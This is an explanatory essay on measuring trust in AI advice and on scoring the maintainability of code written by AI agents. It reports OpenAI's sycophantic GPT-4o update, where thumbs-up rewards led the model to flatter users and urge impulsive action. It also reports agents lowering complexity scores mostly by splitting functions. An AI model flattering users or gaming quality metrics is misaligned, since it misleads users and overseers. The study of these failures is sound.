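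Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something. Parents who trust a babysitter with their child haven't trusted him to paint the nursery purple, even if he means well. A programmer may trust a coding assistant to write tests but not to access the customer database. If she rates her trust in the assistant out of seven on a survey, she has to combine those two attitudes into one answer.

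Researchers who study automation use "trust" more broadly, for machines as well as people. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See described it as part of a chain, which *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) summarises as beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, in that order. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, and one can change without the other. A clerk may distrust a program but use it because her employer requires it, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly by hand to stay in practice.

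Trustworthiness depends on what a system is like, regardless of how its users feel about it. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an account with five elements: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. A system can be strong on one and weak on another, so trustworthiness is itself hard to express as a single number.

### Matching trust to the system

Suppose one medical app gives the right answer 95% of the time and another 60%. A trust rating of six out of seven may suit the first app, but it would be dangerous for the second. Too little trust also does harm. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, mentions parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their own and other people's children to measles as a result. Developers can always try to make a program faster, but they can't tell whether trust in a system should go up or down until they know how good the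 system is.

Trust calibration means minimizing the gap between users' trust and the system's trustworthiness. It is not enough as the only objective, because a developer can close the gap by making the system worse. If users expect an app to be right 60% of the time and it is right 90% of the time, adding errors until it reaches 60% would make their trust perfectly calibrated. Trust is also perfectly calibrated when an app is useless and nobody trusts it. A sensible objective therefore also needs to measure how good the system is, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two measures.

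The gap between users' trust and a system's accuracy is also hard to calculate, because users rate trust on a seven-point scale, developers measure accuracy as a percentage, and there is no set accuracy that corresponds to a rating of five. Researchers can ask users to estimate the accuracy instead, but this measures what users believe about the system, and someone who thinks an app is 90% accurate may still be unwilling to rely on it for a cancer diagnosis.

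Whether a user trusts an app too much also depends on which measure of performance their trust is compared with. Suppose an app examines 100 skin lesions, ten of which are melanomas, and flags 20 lesions, including nine of the melanomas. It is wrong about 11 harmless lesions and one melanoma, so it is 88% accurate. It finds 90% of the melanomas, but only 45% of its warnings are correct. A user who believes the app is "about 90% right" has estimated its accuracy well, but will trust its warnings far too much if they apply that figure to them.

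In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgements with several such benchmarks. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. They could earn a bonus for accurate estimates, but not for trusting more or less.

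The participants hardly distinguished between the three questions, so a researcher who asks only about trust may get an answer that is mostly a guess about accuracy. Calibration didn't steadily improve over the 15 cases, although people might need far more practice. The researchers also varied the introduction. Some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that rotating or blurring a photo of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction. Only that warning reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. Which 15 cases a person saw mattered much more than the introduction.

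Ventura and colleagues could calculate all this because they knew which lesions were melanomas. Benk and Sokol argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that researchers now apply trust calibration to many decisions with no known correct answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An app correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The recommendation was accurate and she relied on it, but path length was only part of her problem, and she might have done better to wait or turn back.

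Calibrating trust also requires a stable benchmark, but Benk and Sokol point out that an AI system can change what its user believes or wants. If an assistant persuades someone to care more about salary than free time, its career advice may look better by her new standards than by her old ones. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful when the options and goals are clear. When they aren't, more data may not help, because there may be no settled answer against which to judge the user's trust.

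### Whether anyone can aim at trust

Elster (1983), in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, discusses mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions with some other purpose. Spontaneity is one example, since a person who tries hard to be spontaneous fails because she is trying. Elster calls the temptation to try anyway the moral fallacy of by-products, and the assumption that somebody produced such a state on purpose the intellectual fallacy. If trust is a state of this kind, a company that trains its system to produce trust will fail to produce it.

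Trust seems to fit the description when people try to produce it in themselves. Baier notes that most adults can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi similarly argues that people don't trust someone to do something because trust would be useful or valuable. Suppose a hospital offers a nurse £1,000 to trust its new diagnostic software. She can follow the software's advice and take the money, but the money gives her no reason to think the advice is right. Baier makes an exception for promises, which people can accept at will, but only where customs already penalise those who break their word.

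People can win others' trust by aiming at it, so trust in general is not a by-product in Elster's strict sense. Madoff aimed at trust and got a great deal of it. O'Neill says that trust "cannot be obtained by direct methods", because the other party gives or withholds it, but she also notes that misplaced trust is valuable to people in the business of duping others. Well-placed trust comes closer to being a by-product, because working on the user's feelings can't produce it unless the system also deserves to be trusted.

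Trust is a more dangerous target than spontaneity. Someone who tries to be spontaneous fails and can tell that they failed. A company that trains a system to raise trust ratings may succeed, but it can't tell from the ratings whether it made the system better or just more charming.

### Ratings, continued use and agreement

Opinion polls show some of the limits of trust questionnaires. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. But a patient may have good reason to trust one doctor and not another. Attitudes to a whole profession can be unrelated to the evidence, which makes them easy to collect but not very useful to someone deciding whom to believe. A trust rating for "AI", or even for one chatbot, has a similar weakness if the chatbot is good at grammar and bad at tax law.

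Continued use is easier to record than an attitude, but it is an even weaker measure of trust. Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food. Customers may keep buying there, suspiciously and anxiously, because they have nowhere else to go. She writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". An office worker who opens the company's AI assistant every morning may be in the same position. People also stop using things they trust, as when someone finishes her tax return and doesn't need the tax software until next year.

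Agreement rate, the share of cases in which a user follows the system's advice, is based on actual decisions but does not measure whether the advice was good. Benk and Sokol note that researchers have used such counts to measure both trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are different ideas.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. For each one, they write down an answer, see an adviser's answer, and then make a final choice. The adviser is right 80 times. Ana and Ben are each right 70 times on their first attempt, including on all 20 questions the adviser gets wrong. In their final choices, both agree with the adviser 80 times. But Ana follows only the correct advice, while Ben follows all 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones.

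| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the advice | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong at first, then switched to correct advice | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Right at first, then resisted wrong advice | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Final answers that are right | 100 | 60 |

Ben would have got 80 right by always copying the adviser and 70 by ignoring it. The agreement rate does not reveal that the advice made him worse.

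The middle two rows give two ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to correct advice. Ana scores 100% and Ben 33%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right at first resists wrong advice. Ana scores 100% and Ben 0%. Both ratios leave out the 50 questions on which the user's first answer and the advice were both right, because agreement there doesn't show whether the user can tell good advice from bad.

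A developer who wants one objective still has to combine the two ratios. Someone who always follows the adviser scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse. A simple average gives both people 50%. That might be reasonable for film recommendations, but if the adviser suggests drug doses, accepting a bad dose may be much worse than rejecting a good one, so someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters before combining the ratios.

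The second ratio, relative self-reliance, can also improve because the adviser gets worse. If the adviser gave absurd answers to ten more questions that Ben had got right, and he rejected them all, his ratio would rise from 0% to 33%, even though he would be no better at spotting the adviser's plausible mistakes.

### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. They selected these from 729 results after searching two databases for work published since 2018. They included only peer-reviewed experiments with human participants and an objective measure of appropriate reliance, which excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind.

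Even these studies had no common measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong advice. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. The terms also varied. If a person starts with the wrong answer, gets correct advice and switches, this is "appropriate reliance" under the traditional approach but "beneficial over-reliance" under another approach in the review.

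Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Second opinions helped, as did designs that made people think before accepting advice. Showing the system's uncertainty made no difference, nor did explanations based on similar examples or on the most important inputs. Difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the system had negative effects.

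Most of the evidence comes from settings unlike professional work. Twenty of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and seven used simulated AI systems. Twenty studies had participants answer before seeing the advice, because the two ratios used to measure reliance require a first answer. Ventura and colleagues note that committing to an answer first also reduces over-reliance, so people who see the advice straight away may do worse than the published figures suggest.

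### Errors in displayed reasoning

Many AI systems now show written reasoning with their answers. This could help people decide when to rely on an answer, provided they notice flaws in the reasoning. Park and colleagues tested this with 800 people and 400 moral scenarios, each made up of an image and a short text. A model had written an argument that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some arguments intact and put one error into each of the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident.

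Each participant saw one argument. They said whether it contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Argument | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

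People appropriately trusted flawed arguments less, but the drop depended on noticing the flaw. Among people who saw a flawed argument, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for intact arguments. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice and also the most common ones found in unaltered arguments written by six models.

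People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. A developer who monitored only trust could therefore switch to more confident wording without noticing that users had become less likely to report errors.

Automated checkers can only partly replace attentive readers. When Park and colleagues asked the six models to find the errors, the models also did worst on missing steps. A prompt that asked about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then wrongly flagged half of the intact arguments.

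The experiment is a limited guide to everyday use. Participants made no decision with real consequences, and some may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. They also answered the question about errors first, which may have made them more suspicious.

Trust ratings correlated strongly with agreement (0.82). This suggests a risk in training a system on users' ratings, because telling users what they already think may be an easier way to please them than reasoning well. However, the correlation doesn't prove that agreement causes trust, and the experiment didn't involve flattery.

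### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

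For example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9 (the numbers are invented). On the main signal alone, the honest reply wins. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9, so training starts to favour flattery even though the main signal is as accurate as before.

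Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their responses with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, yet none of its launch tests measured it.

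OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

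OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The account therefore doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. It is stronger evidence about the tests, since user approval in the A/B tests failed to reveal the problem. In earlier experiments with reward models, the proxy score similarly rose while the gold score fell, but those researchers could measure the gold score.

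A thumbs-up is a poor sign of trustworthiness partly because users give it so early. The owner of the weak business plan can approve of the flattering reply at once, but may need a year to discover that the advice was bad. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch some bad advice, but not the kind whose effects the user never learns about. A user whom a chatbot encourages to quarrel with her sister, for example, may stay grateful for the advice for years.

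OpenAI also said it would start treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for some users, and announcements of even small updates, including their known limitations.

### Popularity as evidence

The users who clicked thumbs-up had read the answers they were judging, but software developers often have to choose between programs they haven't tried, and may be tempted to pick the most popular one. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can star a project, and a newcomer may take a large number of stars as a sign that other programmers trust it.

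Suppose the owner of a new code library buys 5,000 stars from fake accounts. The library now looks safer, though its code hasn't changed. If it secretly copies passwords, the stars will help it reach more victims. A program that picks libraries by star count would make the same mistake as people who trust the stars, but faster.

Removing the fake accounts would make the star count more accurate, but it still wouldn't be good evidence that a library deserves trust. O'Neill discusses advertisements claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and replies that they "jolly well can". Many people who star a library may never have examined its code, and some may have starred it because others did.

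O'Neill recommends looking for evidence about the particular claim or promise at issue. A shopper who knows little about computers can still check the specification, the brand and the guarantee. A guarantee is more informative than a star given to a software library, because the seller has to pay if the computer breaks, while the person who gave the star loses nothing if the library fails.

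## Maintainability: scoring code for changes not yet made

Anyone who builds on a software library also relies on its owners being able to change it later, for example to close a security hole. ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. It divides the quality into five parts:

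- Modularity: changing one component has little effect on the others.
- Reusability: developers can use a component in more than one system.
- Analysability: maintainers can find the cause of a fault or work out what a change would affect.
- Modifiability: maintainers can change the product without introducing faults.
- Testability: people can write useful tests for the product and run them.

The five parts can conflict. A company might turn its tax calculation into a general component that other products can use. That makes the code more reusable, but the extra settings may make it harder to analyse.

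Maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software, according to an analysis by Barry Boehm cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026).

Maintainability is hard to measure because it depends on changes that nobody has asked for yet. Suppose one payroll program keeps every country's tax rates in a single table, and another keeps all the rules for each country in a separate file. The first program is easier to change if the next job is to update the rates everywhere, but the second is easier if the job is to add a country with unusual rules. Nobody can say which program is more maintainable without guessing which jobs will come up.

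Maintainability also depends on who will do the work. If the only programmer who understands the payroll code resigns, the code becomes harder to maintain even though no line has changed. The company can count the hours it spent on changes, but it can't rerun those years with a different design to compare. Even the count can be misleading, because people may request more changes to a program that is easy to change.

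### Complexity and the Maintainability Index

Developers who can't wait ten years to see how hard code is to maintain often use static code metrics, numbers computed from source code without running or changing it. One of the best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function (a named block of code that does one job). For most code, this is the number of decisions plus one. A function that checks whether an employee is over 65 and whether she works part-time makes two decisions, so its complexity is 3.

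More paths mean more cases to test and more for a reader to keep in mind. But cyclomatic complexity counts every decision equally. A function that checks for 40 tax codes and returns a rate for each has a complexity of 41, though it is easy to read. A function with three nested, badly named conditions can be harder to follow, but its complexity is only 4.

The Maintainability Index combines complexity with two measures of size:

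171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × complexity − 16.2 ln(lines)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and higher scores are better. Volume depends on how many symbols the code contains and how many are different. The constants look odd because Paul Oman and colleagues derived them by regression in the early 1990s, fitting the formula to engineers' ratings of existing systems.

Suppose a developer cuts one long function into ten pieces.

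| | Original function | Each of the ten pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1,000 | 100 |
| Complexity | 10 | 1 |
| Lines | 100 | 10 |
| Maintainability Index | 58 | 110 |

For the original function, the calculation is 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 74.6, or about 58. A tool that averages the index over all functions would report that the code had improved enormously. Yet the developer may simply have cut the function every ten lines and named the pieces "part 1" to "part 10", so that a reader now has to jump between ten places to follow one calculation. (The original function's nine decisions would have to go somewhere, so most pieces would really have a complexity of 2, but that lowers their scores by only 0.23.)

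About 37 of the 51 points gained come from the lower line count, 12 from the lower volume and only 2 from the lower complexity. Putting two statements on every line would halve a function's line count and raise its score by 11 points. A developer would have to remove 49 paths to gain as much by lowering complexity.

Size also explains much of the apparent success of other metrics. In 2001, Khaled El Emam and colleagues found that several design metrics seemed to predict which parts of a large telecommunications program would have faults, but none did once the researchers accounted for each part's size. A larger part has more places for faults, so any metric that rises with size will seem to predict them, even if it adds no information beyond the line count.

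Static metrics can still be useful as warnings. If a tool flags every function with a complexity above 30, a programmer can look at each one, leave the list of tax codes alone and rewrite the function that nobody understands. A false alarm takes her a few minutes to dismiss. The right threshold depends on the kind of code, because quality metrics transfer poorly between programming languages and fields, as Malviya-Thakur and colleagues observe. Their example is a scientist's one-off exploratory notebook, which isn't badly engineered just because it lacks the tests a shared library would need.

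### When coding agents see the score

Researchers now also use static metrics to judge code written by AI agents. *SlopCodeBench*, by Orlanski and colleagues (2026), has an agent write a program and then extends the specification several times, so the agent has to build on its own code. Besides hidden tests, it uses two static measures. Verbosity reflects needless and duplicated code, while erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents duplicated code and concentrated complexity as they extended their programs.

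In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested what happens when agents receive complexity measurements while they work. Their version of the erosion score weights each function by its complexity times the square root of its length, then calculates the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which has a weight of 160, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, which have a weight of 20 each. Erosion is 160 out of 240, or 67%. If the agent splits the long function into two with complexities of 8 and 9, erosion falls to zero, although the code still contains all 15 of the long function's decisions.

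The experiment used four recent models, two open-weight (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two proprietary (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). After each change, the agents received a list of the functions they had just edited whose complexity exceeded 6, with a request to bring them under the limit. A comparison group received the same instructions without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench tasks, erosion in the comparison group ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. With the measurements, erosion fell almost to zero for all four models.

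The agents' results on hidden tests did not clearly change, though the researchers can't rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench. To see how much of the improvement was linked to splitting functions, they merged functions used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8–18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. Those models had also simplified some of the code, since total branching fell by 14–21%. On another benchmark, in which agents rebuild Python libraries, branching hardly changed for two of those three models.

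Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to be beneficial in much larger programs, where complexity has more time to cause problems. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Their comparison group suggests a measurement isn't always necessary. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminder alone reduced erosion on SlopCodeBench by 38 percentage points, and adding the measurements reduced it by another 4 or 5.

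A static score also offers little guidance once it reaches its maximum. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested agents using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as they refactored code (restructured it without changing what it does) over several rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model reached the top maintainability rating of SonarQube, a popular code-analysis tool. In later rounds, the agents added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, without matching gains in quality.

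### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Tests run the program, so they are harder to satisfy by moving lines around, but they mostly check what the program does today. An agent can pass them with a quick fix for the exact cases tested or with a general solution that the next programmer can extend.

The maintainers who decide which changes go into a shared codebase also consider its future. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. OpenAI has since stopped using this set to evaluate its models.

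The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. The researchers used this figure as a baseline, so a model whose changes won approval 34% of the time would score 50%. Changes that failed the automated tests counted as rejected. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Even after this adjustment for inconsistent human decisions, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

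Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written, for example verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. Only the last reason is mainly about maintainability, so the 24-point gap also includes ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Code quality was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for the Anthropic models.

The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and they think better prompts might solve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human changes.

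Tests need maintenance too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared changes that agents helped write with human changes in the same projects. The new tests were similar, and there was no detectable difference in how well they covered the new code. But the agent-supported changes updated or deleted fewer existing tests. Developers who judge code by its tests therefore need someone to keep those tests up to date.

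### Building on earlier changes

A maintainer who approves a change is still predicting how it will affect later work. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested that effect more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They deleted the contents of some functions in a real project and asked an agent to rewrite them. The new functions had to pass the project's existing tests. An agent then tried to solve a real problem from the project's history, once with the rewritten functions and once with the human originals.

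The researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, the models solved fewer problems when they built on agent code. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Claude improved by 6.2 percentage points on one benchmark, but that was a single extra problem out of 16. Each test ran only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

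Patel and colleagues then took the problems that a model had solved with only one of the two versions, and compared the versions on four static metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, after the first change and again after the second. Of these eight comparisons, only the difference in lines of code after the second change helped to predict which version would succeed.

Differences in how the code handled errors and unexpected input were more informative. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with an empty value. Both passed the existing tests. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 83% higher. These differences still explain only a small part of the gap, since an AI judge linked one to the failed test in about a fifth of the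 cases the researchers examined.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through three changes in a row. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

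Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required passing the tests from all earlier tasks. The table uses this stricter standard and groups the tasks by the state of the agent's own code at the start.

| State of the agent's own code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
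|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Most of the loss therefore came from faults the agent had left behind. When its earlier code passed all the tests, there was no measurable disadvantage. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the work was missing because the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task.

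Some of the 14-point gap also comes from the benchmark's design. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they couldn't know which ones they had failed. In an ordinary project, an agent can usually run the existing tests and fix what it broke before anyone builds on it. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents do so after every change.

Code that passes its current tests can still cause failures later. In one sequence of tasks, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The original developer had fixed the problem once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Then the project added code that relied on the wider fix, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on an unrelated task.

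The two studies' results differ for code that passes its tests. CodeThread's rewritten functions passed their tests, yet agents often did worse with them. The newer models in SWE-Maintain may write better code, or its tasks may be too small to show the problem. Half of its projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines, and the typical developer change affected 17 lines. The SWE-Maintain result is also less certain for the new task alone, where the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 4 points.

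Both studies suggest that static metrics predict later problems poorly. Pan and colleagues examined six properties of the agents' changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted when an agent's code would make the next task harder. Simpler code was associated with some extra successes, but the most consistent advantage came when an earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed. Measuring that overlap in advance would require knowing the next task.

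### One score for a long series of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns performance over a longer period into a single number. The benchmark covers 100 stretches of real project history, averaging 233 days and 71 recorded changes each. One agent compares the current code with tests for the final version and writes a short list of requirements, then another edits the code. They repeat this up to 20 times.

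After each round, the code gets a score between −1 and 1. The score is 0 if the code passes as many tests as at the start, and 1 if it passes as many as the developers' final version. EvoScore is a weighted average of these scores in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The researchers set γ to at least 1 to measure maintainability, because code that is hard to change should cause more trouble in later rounds.

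Suppose agent X scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds, and agent Y scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. X wins by 0.60 to 0.53 if γ is 1, but Y wins by 0.64 to 0.51 if γ is 2. The choice of γ depends on how much someone cares about later results compared with earlier ones, which the test data can't determine. Among real models, those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose in the ranking as γ increased, while those from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek fell.

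A low score in later rounds may mean that the code has become hard to maintain, that the remaining tasks are harder, or both. Pan and colleagues designed their paired comparison to separate these two explanations. EvoScore is more useful for measuring whether an agent can keep a project going than for measuring how maintainable its code is.

Most of the 20 models Chen and colleagues tested in early 2026 struggled by that standard. They completed less than a quarter of the projects without a regression, meaning a change that broke something that used to work. Only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions in more than half. However, the instructions barred the agents from running tests, which would have helped them notice regressions.

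Chen and colleagues also compared the models' successful solutions with the developers' code. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, which checks things like naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. The researchers conclude that the models write tidy but overly complex code. The index is weak evidence for this because it depends so heavily on function size. The agents also had instructions to make only necessary changes, which gave them little reason to restructure code.

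### Follow-up work in real projects

Researchers can also track agent-written code after a project accepts it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 agent-written changes to popular open-source projects for 30 days. They looked for later changes that fixed a fault in the original. Human reviewers and a language model checked the matches. About 4.5% of the agent-written changes needed such a fix.

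When the researchers compared agent and human changes over the same period, the fix rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 70% of the fixes. All the changes date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so they don't show how newer agents perform.

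A count of fixes misses faults that nobody notices, and it makes a team that repairs faults quickly look worse than one that ignores them. Other measures give different results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers more than 26,000 accepted changes and finds that changes from all five agents needed no more follow-up work, relative to their size, than human changes. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, but reversed changes by the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often.

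Some researchers measure how long code survives before someone modifies it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code in 182 projects. They found no significant difference between agents and people in how soon others changed their code, but a larger share of the changes to agent code were corrections.

Rahman and colleagues asked how much such results depend on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole changes and whether to compare code only within the same project. For agents that people supervise closely, mainly GitHub Copilot, the code generally lasted longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, people modified the code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when each line counted as independent evidence. That number fell to 3 when the researchers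 allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

The second approach is more reliable, because a programmer who replaces a file of 1,000 lines has made one decision, not 1,000. But even a perfect measure of survival would be hard to interpret. Code may stay the same for years because it works well, nobody uses it, or everyone is afraid to touch it.

### When the maintainers are AI agents

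The ISO definition refers to the intended maintainers. These may increasingly be AI agents, so the code that scores best may change even if the definition doesn't. An agent can read a 500-line function in seconds and doesn't get bored by repetition. But it may start each session with no memory of the last, and it can't remember a colleague explaining why the payroll program treats March differently. For an agent, written explanations and good tests may matter more than short functions.

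Chapados and colleagues point out that ideas about clean code come from human programmers, and that nobody knows whether they suit language models. Some evidence suggests they partly do. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial score from 1 to 10 that combines several signs of poor code. Earlier research had linked low scores to slower work and more faults among human developers.

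The researchers had AI agents review and fix 465 code changes, using three language models. They measured cost in tokens, since users usually pay by the token. Each extra point on the score was associated with 3.5–6.1% lower costs, so a typical good file would cost roughly a fifth to a third less than a typical poor one. But the relationship largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for file size, much as El Emam's did for faults. They think poor code costs more partly because it tends to be in large files, which agents have to read. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, the company that sells the score.

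AI maintainers could also make maintainability easier to measure. Before choosing between two payroll programs, a company could write 20 plausible future requests, such as adding a tax rate or supporting another country, and have AI agents attempt each one on both programs overnight. It could then compare the agents' success rates and costs on each program. Having human programmers do this would be far too expensive for most decisions.

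The result would depend on whether the 20 requests resembled the real ones. If the company rewarded its coding agents for doing well on this test, they might also prepare the program for those requests and neglect others, another case of Goodhart's law. The company would have to change the requests regularly, and someone would still have to decide how likely each kind was.

A good result for agents also wouldn't show that people could maintain the program. Neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain tested human programmers on agent-written code. A company may need human programmers when an agent can't find a serious fault, when a regulator asks how the program calculates pensions, or when the price of the AI service goes up. If agents and people find different programs easier to change, the company has to decide how much to pay so that people can still take over.

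## How outcomes are spread across people

Today's customers pay to keep a program readable, but later customers get most of the benefit, so even a maintenance budget distributes costs and benefits. Vamplew and colleagues point out that any decision affecting several people involves several objectives. A welfare function is a formula that combines these people's outcomes into one score. A computer can easily apply the formula once someone has put a number on how well each person does. Choosing the formula is harder, because people who agree on all the numbers may still disagree about which distribution is best. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call the definition of fairness an open-ended design choice with moral and political implications.

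### Three bus timetables

Suppose a city is choosing between three bus timetables. The table shows how many hours a month each timetable would save each of four residents, compared with walking.

| Timetable | Hours saved | Total | Nash product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 256 | 4 |
| B | 3, 5, 6, 8 | 22 | 720 | 3 |
| C | 1, 6, 9, 13 | 29 | 702 | 1 |

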